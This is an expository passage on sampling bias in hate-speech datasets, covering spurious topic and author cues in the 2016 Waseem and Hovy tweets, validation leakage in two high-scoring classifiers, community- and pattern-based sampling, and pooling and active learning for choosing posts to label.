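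The word "Jew" occurs 256 times in the Warner dataset, where 14.3% of posts are abusive. If the word and the label were unrelated, about 37 of those mentions would be in abusive posts, but almost 80% are, or roughly 200. The PMI is log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.143), or about 2.5 bits. The maximum in this dataset, for a word that occurs only in abusive posts, is 2.8 bits, so "Jew" comes close to it despite being a neutral identity term. A classifier that learns this cue is liable to flag people who mention that they are Jewish.

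PMI values can't be compared directly between datasets with different shares of abuse. In Wiegand and colleagues' version of the 2016 tweets, 35.3% are abusive, so the maximum is only 1.5 bits. Ranking words by PMI within a dataset is more useful, provided one ignores very rare words, because a word that occurs once, in an abusive post, also gets the maximum.

The Founta dataset and the 2016 dataset both consist of tweets, but their rankings are very different. Founta's top ten are all swear words, slurs and insults. The top ten for the 2016 dataset are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Many of its sexist tweets complain about women commentating on football, and it has few harmless tweets about football. The other two focused datasets have similar oddities. In Warner, "Hollywood" and "CBS" predict abuse because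 of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In Kumar, ordinary Arabic first names predict abuse.

### Testing whether the classifier used them

Wiegand and colleagues then trained FastText on the 2016 dataset and gave it 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. So at least 325 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were false alarms, and precision was at most about 7%.

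This is the most direct evidence in the case, because it shows what the classifier did with tweets that nobody had picked for being hateful. The classifier used "football" as a shortcut, so the word was more than a spurious cue in the data. However, Wiegand and colleagues do not report how many random tweets on other subjects the classifier flagged. A classifier trained on data that is a third abusive may flag too much of everything, and some of the 70% could be due to that.

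They also deleted words from the dataset, retrained the classifier and tested it again by cross-validation. It scored 80.5 with all words, 76.3 without the 17 query words, and 74.7 without 25 topic words. The researchers had picked those 25 from the 100 words with the highest PMI because they seemed unrelated to abuse. The query words had become cues for both classes, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

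Taken at face value, these removals account for four to six points. That is a small drop, since the classifier without topic words still had a macro F1 of 74.7, and one that never flags anything would get about 39 on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues regard the drop as an underestimate because other biased words remained, and they are probably right. A classifier that has lost "football" and "commentator" can still use the names of teams and presenters. But the drop also includes some legitimate evidence. "Feminazi" and the anti-Black slur are query words, and any good detector would use them. Even "commentator" helps a reader understand which stereotype a tweet relies on. The experiment therefore measures how much the classifier needed those particular words, which is not quite the same as how much of its score came from sampling.

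A cruder rule does surprisingly well on much the same tweets. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) combined the sexist and harmless tweets from 2016 with a later collection of benevolent sexism, tweets that praise women in ways that belittle them. Their rule labels a tweet sexist if it contains any word that refers to gender by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". It needs no training, and it reached a macro F1 of 73 on a balanced test, where guessing would get about 50. Part of that score is reasonable, since sexist tweets usually mention men or women. But the rule can work only if the harmless tweets seldom do. The two classes differ in topic, so a few words can separate them, and Samory and colleagues attribute the rule's success to how the classes were collected.

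### Testing on other people's data

The last column of the table above shows the results of cross-dataset tests, in which Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on one dataset and tested it on another that a different team had collected differently. A shortcut learned from one dataset should not help on another. The classifier trained on the 2016 tweets scored between 53.0 (on Razavi) and 61.7 (on Warner), compared with 80.5 on its own dataset. Wiegand and colleagues concluded that the 80.5 was high because of bias in the data.

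Poor performance on other datasets is weaker evidence of biased sampling than it looks, because classifiers trained on any of the six datasets score lower on the others. Averaged over the other five datasets, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's 2016 tweets lost 22 points. Those trained on Kaggle, Founta, Razavi and Warner lost 17 to 18 points, and the one trained on Kumar lost 8. The 2016 classifier's average loss was the largest, but only about four points larger than the losses for datasets that Wiegand and colleagues consider much less biased. The largest single loss was 28 points, when the Kaggle classifier was tested on the 2016 tweets.

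Some of these losses are unrelated to shortcuts. In a review of such experiments, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) trace the differences between datasets to platforms and label definitions as well as to search terms and topics. Waseem and Hovy looked for attacks on minorities and women, while the Kaggle labels cover any toxic comment, so a classifier trained on the 2016 tweets was never trained to flag one Wikipedia editor calling another an idiot. The share of abusive posts also varies from 9.6% to 58.1% across datasets, and a classifier that has learned to flag a third of posts will do badly at either end of that range.

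The labels add to the difficulty. Samory and colleagues took 678 of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist and showed each to five crowd workers. At least three of the five agreed with the label for only 278 tweets (41%). In one of the doubtful tweets, tagged #mkr, the writer wished that the contestant Kat would be repeatedly run over by a bus. The tweet is vicious, but nothing in it concerns her sex. Flagging such tweets will look like an error when a classifier trained on this dataset is tested on one with stricter labels, and failing to flag them will look like an error in the reverse test.

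### Three accounts

A year before Wiegand and colleagues published, Klubička and Fernández had noticed that three accounts posted 83% of the hateful tweets they could still download from the dataset. In May 2017, 5,068 of those tweets were available. One account had posted 1,927 labelled racist, and two others had posted 1,320 and 964 labelled sexist. Only five users had posted any of the racist tweets, most of which attack Islam. Klubička and Fernández concluded that the racist part of the dataset represents what those five people wrote on Twitter and cannot stand for racism in general.

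Wiegand and colleagues found the same pattern, with 99% of the racist tweets coming from one account. FastText is not given the author of a tweet, but it can learn an author's favourite subjects and turns of phrase. Under cross-validation, the held-out tweets come from the same authors as the training tweets, so the author is a confounder. Wiegand and colleagues point to two studies that reported better results after giving their classifiers information about authors, but both used only this dataset. On a platform where many thousands of people post abuse, this information should help much less.

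The most prolific "sexist" account, Yes You're Sexist, retweeted people who began sentences with "I'm not sexist, but..." in order to shame them, according to HuffPost UK's *'Yes, You're Sexist' Twitter Account Kicks Misogyny In The Balls*. Its tweets were therefore largely other people's words, so a classifier could not have learned the owner's writing style from them, but it could have learned how the owner searched for tweets. "Not", "sexist", "call" and "#notsexist" are among the ten most frequent terms in the tweets labelled sexist, and about 30% of the hateful tweets contain "RT", the marker of a retweet. The account probably also explains the football words, since none of the 17 query words concerns sport, and complaints about female commentators are the sort of remark that people preface with "I'm not sexist". If so, the strongest spurious cues in the dataset came from the account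 owner's keyword search, which Waseem and Hovy inherited by including the account's tweets.

### Two near-perfect scores

In 2017 and 2018, two teams reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 on the 2016 dataset, by far the best at the time. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran both teams' code, reproduced the scores, and found a mistake in each.

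Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) built their classifier in two stages. A neural network learned a vector for each word from the labelled tweets, and a second program then classified tweets using those vectors. They ran the cross-validation only on the second stage, so the network had already trained on the labels of every tweet, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training tweets alone, macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

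Agrawal and Awekar (2018) wanted more hateful examples, so they oversampled, putting each hateful tweet into the dataset three times. Oversampling is common and harmless if it happens after the split, but they did it before. With a 15% test set, a hateful test tweet has a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) that at least one of its two other copies is in the training data, so a classifier can identify nearly all of them by memorizing copies. Arango and colleagues put the recall of this method at only 38%, but that is the chance that any given hateful tweet has copies in both parts, including tweets that never reach the test set. When they oversampled only the training data, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

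These 20 and 15 points came from validation errors and would have occurred even on a perfectly sampled dataset. To see what individual users contributed to the accuracy, Arango and colleagues split the data again so that no user had tweets in both the training and test sets. They also trained classifiers on the whole dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a competition on detecting hate against immigrants and women.

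| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues' method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported, rerun by Arango and colleagues | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Validation error corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both training and test (two classes) | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on SemEval 2019 (two classes) | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Without shared users, the two classifiers found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Judging by their precision and recall, just over half of the test tweets were hateful, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 32. The method that had scored 94.5 now did barely better than that.

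However, the collapse does not isolate the effect of authors. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in the training part, so the biggest accounts, each with far more than 15% of a class, had to be there too. The hateful test tweets could come only from smaller accounts, which wrote about different things, so the split removes author and topic cues together. It also raises the proportion of hateful tweets from about a third to about a half, so the drop from 73 or 80 to these scores does not measure the effect of the shortcuts alone.

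Arango and colleagues' thought experiment better isolates the effect of who wrote the tweets. It uses a rule that labels every tweet from one of the two most prolific accounts sexist, every tweet from the other racist, and everything else neither. The first account wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the second wrote 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues give this rule a macro F1 of 87. Averaging the three class scores, as they do in their experiments, lowers it to about 84, which still beats both corrected classifiers. A program could therefore score high on this dataset without analysing the text of any tweet. The thought experiment doesn't show whether the real classifiers relied on authorship, since their only input was text.

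Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset by allowing each user at most 250 tweets per class and adding the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection, which gave 7,006 tweets. On SemEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one method and 62 for the other, which they took as support for their view that the distribution of users matters. But the retrained classifiers were mostly flagging more tweets. Their precision was 45% and 48%, only slightly better than flagging at random, since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 59 for that class. Macro F1, which penalises over-flagging, rose from 47 to 52 and 54. Even this smaller gain cannot be credited to the cap on users alone, because the added tweets brought new topics as well as new authors.

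### The same comparison inside one source

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets that differed in platform and labelling as well as sampling, and any of these differences could explain why the focused datasets scored lower. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, isolated the effect of sampling by applying both kinds to the same pool of posts. They did this with two pools, the Kaggle dataset of Wikipedia discussions and a larger one of 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments. They drew six subsets of 20,000 posts from each pool, three at random and three made up of posts that contained topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They then trained and tested a classifier within each subset, using single words and sequences of two or three words as features.

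| Pool | Sample | Abusive posts | F1, abusive class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 | 62.2 |

Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples from both pools, as Wiegand and colleagues would have predicted. In macro F1, the difference was 6.6 points for Wikipedia and 2.7 for Civil Comments, against 18 points between the extremes in the earlier study. Razo and Kübler compare those 18 points with a difference of about 1% in their own results, but the 1% is not in macro F1. The Wikipedia difference is well beyond chance, since repeated random samples from that pool varied by only about two points in abusive-class F1. The Civil Comments difference is closer to what chance could produce.

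Even so, random samples from the two pools were 16 points apart, which supports Razo and Kübler's conclusion that the source of the texts matters more than how they were chosen. Source here includes the labelling, since the two pools also define abuse differently. Narrowing the topic did not make detection harder. When Razo and Kübler collected only Civil Comments posts that mentioned "Trump", 13.6% were abusive, and F1 for the abusive class was 38.9, higher than in the random sample.

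Their results also cast doubt on the link between focused sampling and implicit abuse. They asked three native speakers to rate the words in a smaller, hand-checked version of the lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues had used, and kept only those that at least two considered abusive. This cut the list from 551 words to 151, removing words such as "aloof" and "gossip". Explicit abuse, as measured with the shorter list, was about as common in the topic samples from Wikipedia as in the random ones (65% and 64%), and more common in the topic samples from Civil Comments (39% against 32%). Wiegand and colleagues' three focused datasets may contain more implicit abuse for other reasons, such as the platforms they came from.

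These results do not make the score of 80.5 on the 2016 tweets more credible. Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on posts from the same sample, so a shortcut would have raised their scores unnoticed. They left training on one kind of sample and testing on the other for future work. Their topic samples also lacked the 2016 dataset's unusual reliance on a few prolific accounts, because they drew them from large pools of comments and did not seek out such accounts. Their results do weaken the broader claim that sampling explains most of the difference between abuse datasets. The evidence against the 80.5 comes from the football tweets and the three accounts, and it does not depend on comparing datasets.

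## Collecting posts at random, by community or by sentence pattern

The cooking show, the football talk and the three prolific accounts in the 2016 dataset all came from searches for particular words and users. Instead of using a list of slurs and topic words, a team can sample a platform at random, take posts from chosen communities or threads, or look for one type of sentence. These methods find some of the hate that such a list misses, but each has its own confounder.

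### Random samples

To draw a random sample, a team collects all the posts from a platform over some period, or a random feed of them, then picks posts at random for people to label. Wording doesn't affect the choice, so explicit and implicit hate appear in their natural proportions. Collecting enough abusive posts this way is expensive because they are rare. Vidgen and Derczynski describe two datasets collected without targeting abuse, in which only 1% of the posts were abusive. Wang and colleagues name only four datasets out of 135 that used random sampling.

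Random sampling becomes practical where hate is common. Gab is a social network that opened in 2016 and has almost no moderation, according to *Understanding the Use of the Term "Weaponized Autism"*. *What is Gab?* says the site welcomes people banned from other networks and attracts far-right users, conspiracy theorists and trolls. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) presents about 27,700 random Gab posts labelled by 18 annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that they made 86,529 judgments, or about three per post.

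*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used 24,353 of these posts to train classifiers, and 2,027 of them (8.3%) were hateful. At that rate, a team needs to label about 12,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones, compared with about 143,000 at the rate in HateDay's random tweets. The paper's test set was 23% hateful because it was balanced across target groups, so scores on it do not show how well the classifiers would do on random Gab posts.

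Random sampling did not stop the classifiers from relying on identity terms. Kennedy and colleagues picked 25 such words, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", from those that a simple word-count classifier had weighted most heavily towards hate. They then collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none was hateful. BERT, fine-tuned on the Gab posts, flagged 22% of them on average as hateful. One flagged text said that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". Some of the false alarms may be due to other differences between newspaper articles and Gab posts.

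The sample represented Gab accurately. A Gab post that mentions Muslims may well be much more likely to be hateful than one that doesn't, and a random sample reproduces that link. But the link is a property of Gab's users and weakens on a platform where Muslims discuss their own lives, so the platform is the confounder. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that researchers have drawn more data from far-right communities than from far-left ones, so many classifiers may have learned a right-wing style of speech along with the hate.

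Random sampling is often suggested for small languages, because they may have no good list of slurs and a few thousand labels may cover a sizeable share of everything people post in them. Choosing a small language does not make hate more common, as the 0.16% rate in random Nigerian tweets showed, so annotators still have to read as many posts to find each hateful one. The program that identifies the language is also a filter, and it may discard posts that mix two languages, which may be how many of the users write.

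### Boosted random samples

Boosting a random sample with posts that are likely to be abusive means annotators label fewer posts for each abusive one they find. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public 1% feed over eleven days in spring 2017. They removed spam, retweets, tweets with hardly any text and tweets not in English. A program then rated how negative each remaining tweet was and counted its offensive words, using Hatebase and a dictionary of swear words. Tweets that were strongly negative and contained at least one listed word went into the boosted pool.

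In trial rounds on 300 tweets, crowd workers could not reliably tell offensive, abusive and aggressive language apart, so Founta and colleagues merged the three into "abusive". They also dropped cyberbullying and kept "hateful", "spam" and "normal". Five workers then labelled each of 80,000 tweets, 70,000 chosen at random and 10,000 from the boosted sample.

Founta and colleagues compared the two parts by pooling 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones. Abusive and hateful tweets from the random half made up about 4% of the pool, which appears to mean 8% of the random tweets. Abusive and hateful tweets from both halves made up almost half the pool, so the share among boosted tweets was close to 90%. At those rates, the dataset's 70,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets would include 14,600 abusive or hateful ones, or 18%, which is consistent with the 18.5% of all workers' judgments that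 were "abusive" or "hateful". Since "abusive" covers plain profanity, the 8% is not comparable with HateDay's 0.7%.

Founta and colleagues describe the resulting dataset as unbiased, with more examples of the rare classes. But about 9,000 of its 14,600 abusive or hateful tweets came from the boost, where every tweet had to contain a listed word. This probably helps explain why swear words and slurs top the dataset's list of words typical of abuse.

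In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used the decisions of Wikipedia's moderators, rather than a word list, to collect a sample with a higher share of personal attacks. They first drew 37,611 random comments from the 63 million on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten crowd workers read each comment, and 0.9% were personal attacks. Then, for each time Wikipedia had blocked a user for such attacks, they took five comments the user had written around then. Of these 78,126 comments, 16.9% were attacks. At these rates, finding 1,000 attacks would require labelling about 111,000 random comments, or 5,900 comments from blocked users.

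This method can catch misspelled or veiled attacks, because nobody specified the wording. Its confounder is the moderators' attention. About 97% of the attacks in the combined dataset come from users whom moderators had noticed and blocked, and people who attack others more discreetly are scarce in it. The design is unusually good in another respect, because the blocked users also wrote about 64,900 of the 102,200 harmless comments. A classifier that learned to recognise their style or favourite subjects and flagged everything they wrote would therefore be wrong five times out of six.

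### Communities, pages and threads

Saleem and colleagues did not label comments by hand. They chose the most active Reddit forums devoted to attacking Black people, fat people and women, and counted all 1.98 million comments in them as hateful. They used random comments from the rest of Reddit as harmless examples. The method takes little work and captures hate without slurs. But the label only records where a comment was posted, so ordinary chat in the hateful forums is also counted as hateful.

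Most of what people write in a hateful forum can be harmless. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, had people label posts from the forum Stormfront sentence by sentence and let them read the surrounding text. In the version that Kennedy and colleagues used, 1,427 of 10,873 sentences (13%) were hateful. The figure would be higher for whole comments, and the Reddit forums may have been worse, but a large part of what Saleem and colleagues counted as hate was probably harmless. When they read the comments that their classifier had "missed" in the racist forum, most were harmless, such as a complaint that banning people by internet address achieves nothing.

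Saleem and colleagues' classifiers were 74% to 82% accurate on Voat, a Reddit lookalike, and on independent web forums. This is only weak evidence against a shortcut, because the Voat communities had the same names as the Reddit ones and, as the researchers say, a similar user base. The harmless test comments also came from communities chosen at random or from a general discussion board, so a classifier could succeed by recognising a forum's favourite topic and slang. When they trained on one target group and tested on another, accuracy fell to between 51% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A shortcut need not explain all of that drop, since insults for fat people differ from insults for Black people.

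Saleem and colleagues also report that results stayed similar when only one test comment in 1,000 came from a hateful forum. Accuracy can stay similar under that change, but precision cannot. On balanced data, one of their classifiers for the racist forum had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.73, so it flagged about 11% of the harmless comments. With 100 harmless comments for every hateful one, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

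For *Impact and Dynamics of Hate and Counter Speech Online*, Garland, Young and colleagues (2021) collected about 9 million tweets from some 3,700 accounts linked to two organised groups on German Twitter. Reconquista Germanica was a far-right troll army that tried to influence the 2017 election, and Reconquista Internet formed in 2018 to oppose it. The researchers labelled everything from the first group "hate" and everything from the second "counter speech", then trained classifiers on the text. On held-out tweets from the two groups, F1 was 0.76, or 0.88 if the system could decline to classify the 43% of tweets it was least sure of.

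Garland and colleagues acknowledge that they were classifying "speech that is typical of RG vs. RI members". The words most typical of "hate" were Merkel and variants of "migrant", while those most typical of "counter speech" concerned Nazis and far-right rallies. At least two of 28 German speakers rated each of 5,000 tweets on a scale from counter speech to hate speech, and their ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.94, so the scores do track something that readers recognise. But the classifier's scale runs from one political camp to the other, and a sour tweet about Merkel's refugee policy would probably land near "hate" whether or not it attacked anyone. The researchers also estimated that about 30% of replies in political conversations were hateful before the second group formed. Those conversations did attract trolls, but it is safer to read the figure as an estimate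 of how many replies resembled the far-right group's tweets.

The remedy is to use communities only to find posts, and to have people label them. Vidgen and colleagues did this for the Contextual Abuse Dataset, released in 2021. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes it as about 25,000 Reddit entries from 16 communities known for abuse, none of which supplied more than a fifth of the entries. Two trained annotators read each entry with its whole thread and settled disagreements under an expert's supervision. The labels separate attacks on identities, on affiliations such as political parties, and on individuals, and they also mark counter speech and slurs used without hate. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that 18.4% of the entries are abusive. Both classes come from the same 16 communities, so the community no longer determines the label, though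 it can still help predict it if some communities are much more abusive than others.

Researchers can also collect the comments under chosen pages or posts. *Who are the haters?* uses reader comments from the Facebook pages of three leading news outlets in each of four languages. The topics of the posts then affect which kinds of hate appear in the comments. *HateBR* (2021) is a Brazilian dataset of Instagram comments, and 70% of the posts they came from were about the government. Annotators marked 496 comments as hatred of a party's supporters, 97 as sexism and 47 as religious intolerance. A classifier trained on *HateBR* therefore gets many examples of partisan hatred and very few of religious hatred.

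### Sentence patterns

*On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) searched for implicit hate by sentence pattern. They looked for tweets in which an identity group is the subject of a verb with a negative meaning, as in "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms." The groups were gay people, lesbians, Jews, Muslims and women, named with neutral terms, not slurs. People then labelled the matches and judged 57% of them abusive.

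The pattern is still a filter on words, because it needs group names and negative verbs. It differs from a list of slurs because its matches are nearly all implicit, and because harmless and abusive tweets share the same form. A sentence reporting that Muslims suffer discrimination could match as well as one accusing them of something, so within the dataset a classifier cannot infer the label from the form alone. The dataset leaves out contempt expressed as a question, a joke or a remark about "them", so a classifier trained on it has no such examples to learn from.

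To see how much this matters, Parent and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on the pattern tweets and tested them on other tweets containing implicit abuse of any form, which they had relabelled by whether the abuse targeted an identity group.

| Macro F1 | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern tweets | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Tweets of any form | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
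| Any form, with harmless tweets as the negative class | 51.8 | 44.1 | 59.9 |
| Any form, same identity groups only | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Any form, after adding some of these tweets to training | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

The scores fell by 15 to 21 points, leaving two of the classifiers not much better than guessing. Part of the fall came from a change of task, because the negative class in the pattern data consists of harmless statements about identity groups, while in the first test it was almost entirely abuse aimed at someone else. However, substituting harmless tweets did not help, and limiting the hateful tweets to the original groups recovered only 1 to 7 points.

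Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern created a bias, and cite the gain from mixed training as confirmation. But mixed training would have produced a gain whatever the difference between the datasets was, and they also had different annotators and guidelines. A cleaner test would use new tweets about the same five groups, without the pattern, labelled by the same people. The experiment also provides little evidence about large language models, which Parent and colleagues left out because the test tweets might have been in the models' training data. It does show that a score on the pattern tweets is a poor guide to performance on implicit abuse in general.

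### Choosing a method and keeping it clean

The shares below depend on both what each team counted and how it sampled, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

| Sample | What annotators counted | Share | Posts to label for 1,000 | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | Personal attacks | 0.9% | 111,000 | Wikipedia's topics |
| Wikipedia, around blocks | Personal attacks | 16.9% | 5,900 | Users whom moderators caught |
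| Gab, random | Hate speech | 8.3% | 12,000 | Gab's users |
| Twitter 2017, random | Abuse or hate | About 8% | 12,500 | Eleven days of news |
| Twitter 2017, boosted | Abuse or hate | About 90% | 1,100 | Swear words |
| Stormfront | Hateful sentences | 13% | 7,600 | One forum's ideology |
| 16 Reddit communities | Abuse | 18.4% | 5,400 | The communities |
| Sentence pattern | Implicit abuse of groups | 57% | 1,800 | Five group names, one sentence form |

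Whichever method a team uses, it should draw both classes from the same places and period. If the hateful posts come from one forum, the harmless ones should too, and people should label each post. Adding random posts from elsewhere to balance the classes recreates the problem that Saleem and colleagues had.

A cap on posts per author prevents a few accounts from dominating, as they did in the 2016 dataset. The cap of 250 that Arango and colleagues tried still allowed one person to supply 3.6% of their 7,006 tweets. In a dataset of 10,000 posts, a cap of 20 keeps everyone at or below 0.2%. The cap should apply only to training data. A few people may well write much of the hate on a real platform, so capping a representative sample would distort the estimate of how common hate is.

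Annotators often need the thread to judge a reply. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had crowd workers label the same tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset with and without the preceding conversation. They judged 18% abusive without it and 10% with it, and only 6% where the conversation was more than five tweets long. If annotators read the thread, the classifier should receive it too. Otherwise two identical replies can carry different labels, and any spurious cue that separates them becomes useful in training. A team that stores the identifiers of posts and their parents can add context later, as *WAC* (2020) did for Wulczyn and colleagues' comments, restoring about 193,000 conversations. Each thread should stay within a single split of the data.

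Finally, a team should record every filter, including routine ones such as removing retweets, short posts or posts in other languages. If a dataset combines several selection methods, the record should state whether a post had to pass all of them or at least one, because these rules produce very different data. The team should also record how each post was selected, so that others can separate the random part of a boosted dataset and use it to estimate how common attacks are. On Wikipedia, that share is 0.9%, compared with 11.7% in the dataset as a whole.

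### Access to platform data

Random sampling depends more on access to a platform's data than keyword searching does, because a person can search a website by keyword but cannot browse a random 1% of its posts. In 2021 Twitter began offering academics free access to historical conversations, but Garland and colleagues noted that suspensions and deletions had already removed much of the extreme material. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, which put large random samples beyond most academic budgets.

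In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there to give data to researchers who study systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask the platform for data that is already public. For non-public data, they need approval from a national regulator, under rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Gab is far too small for these rules to apply, so researchers who want data from a lightly moderated site like it still depend on public archives, such as the one behind the Gab Hate Corpus.

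## Using models to choose which posts to label

Sampling one forum or one type of sentence requires a team to decide in advance where the hate will be. The team can instead run a classifier over millions of posts and have annotators label some of the high-scoring ones. The classifier can be quite poor, because people still make the final judgement, but it has to find hateful posts more often than random sampling would. A classifier trained on keyword-filtered posts may mostly pick out similar posts, so the old word list would still shape the new dataset.

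### Pooling

Pooling comes from research on search engines. Nobody can read a whole collection to find every document relevant to a query, so researchers run many different search programs and have people judge the documents that any of them ranks highly. Rahman and colleagues adapted this to hate speech in four steps.

1. They collected random tweets from Twitter's public feed in May and June 2017. After removing retweets, duplicates, tweets with links and tweets not in English, they had about 13.6 million.
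2. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older hate speech datasets, which gave 25 models. The kinds ranged from logistic regression to BERT, and the datasets included those of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues.
3. Every model scored every tweet. A tweet joined the pool if at least one model gave it a score at or above a threshold t.
4. They drew tweets at random from the pool and paid people to label them.

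Rahman and colleagues sampled tweets at random in the last step because labelling only the top-ranked ones had yielded less varied hate. The threshold t controls how much the pool can differ from the older datasets. With t = 0, the pool is the whole collection and the method is random sampling. With t close to 1, a tweet enters the pool only if it strongly resembles the hateful examples in one of the older datasets.

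Of the 4,725 tweets in the final dataset, 14.1% were hateful, so finding 1,000 hateful tweets this way takes about 7,100 labels. Including trial rounds, Rahman and colleagues labelled 9,667 tweets from 9,534 authors, none of whom wrote more than 15 of them.

To measure how much hate a word list would have missed, they defined relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful posts − hateful posts with a hate word) ÷ hateful posts with a hate word

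The hate words are those on the list that Founta and colleagues used to boost their sample. The pooled dataset scored 14.6%, and Founta and colleagues' own dataset 10.4%. The formula divides the number of hateful posts without a hate word by the number with one, so these percentages are higher than the share of all hateful posts without a hate word. The pooled dataset has about 667 hateful tweets, of which about 582 contain a hate word and 85 do not, so the share of all hateful tweets without one is 85 ÷ 667, or 12.7%.

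Rahman and colleagues gave four keyword-only datasets a relative coverage of 0% because they reasoned that every post in them contains a listed word. That is true only if the dataset's search terms are on the list. Waseem and Hovy searched for terms including "MKR" and "notallmen". Wiegand and colleagues found an abusive word in fewer than half of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. A dataset built from topic words can contain plenty of hate without slurs, but it lacks hate on other topics, and relative coverage doesn't measure that gap.

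Rahman and colleagues also used the pooled data to test classifiers on hate without hate words. They trained BERT on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. Its F1 for the hateful class was 47.8 on tweets with a hate word and 26.7 on tweets without one. Some of the gap arises because hateful tweets made up 19% of the test tweets with hate words but only 5% of those without, and F1 tends to fall as the target class gets rarer. Recall, which doesn't depend on how rare the class is in the test set, was 55% with hate words and 27% without. But the second figure is based on only 15 hateful tweets, of which BERT found 4, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

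### Active learning

Pooling requires older datasets, which many languages lack. Active learning needs only a few labelled posts to start, called seed posts. A classifier trains on the seed posts and scores the unlabelled ones. A selection rule picks some of these for people to label, and the classifier trains again on everything labelled so far. The cycle repeats until the budget is spent.

Two selection rules are common. Write p(x) for the classifier's estimated probability that post x is hateful. Uncertainty sampling picks the post whose score is closest to one half:

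x* = argmin |p(x) − 0.5|

Certainty sampling picks the post with the highest score:

x* = argmax p(x)

Argmin and argmax stand for the post that makes the expression smallest or largest. Uncertainty is often measured by entropy instead. For two classes, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls evenly on both sides, so it ranks posts from most to least uncertain in the same order as distance from 0.5 does.

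| Post | p(x) | Distance from 0.5 | Entropy (bits) | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.19 | Certainty sampling |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.99 | Uncertainty sampling |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.88 | |
| D | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.14 | |

Uncertainty sampling selects the posts a classifier is least sure about, because labelling them should improve the classifier more than labelling posts it already classifies confidently. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives a second reason why this often beats random selection. Posts near the boundary between two classes tend to be a more even mix of both, so the labelled set is more balanced than the collection it came from.

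Rahman and colleagues argue for certainty sampling when the target class is very rare, because the classifier then needs as many hateful examples as possible. They expect it to be wrong often, so its high scores will also bring in harmless posts that look hateful. They compared certainty and uncertainty sampling by simulation on their 4,725 pooled tweets, starting from five hateful and five harmless seeds and revealing one label at a time. Certainty sampling did better throughout, by the widest margin in the first fifth of the labels. Active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets after half the tweets were labelled, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

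They also report an F1 of at least 0.9 at that halfway point. The calculation combined the human labels for the first half, which are correct by definition, with the classifier's predictions for the second. The score therefore measures the quality of the finished, partly machine-labelled dataset and gives little idea of how the classifier would do on new tweets.

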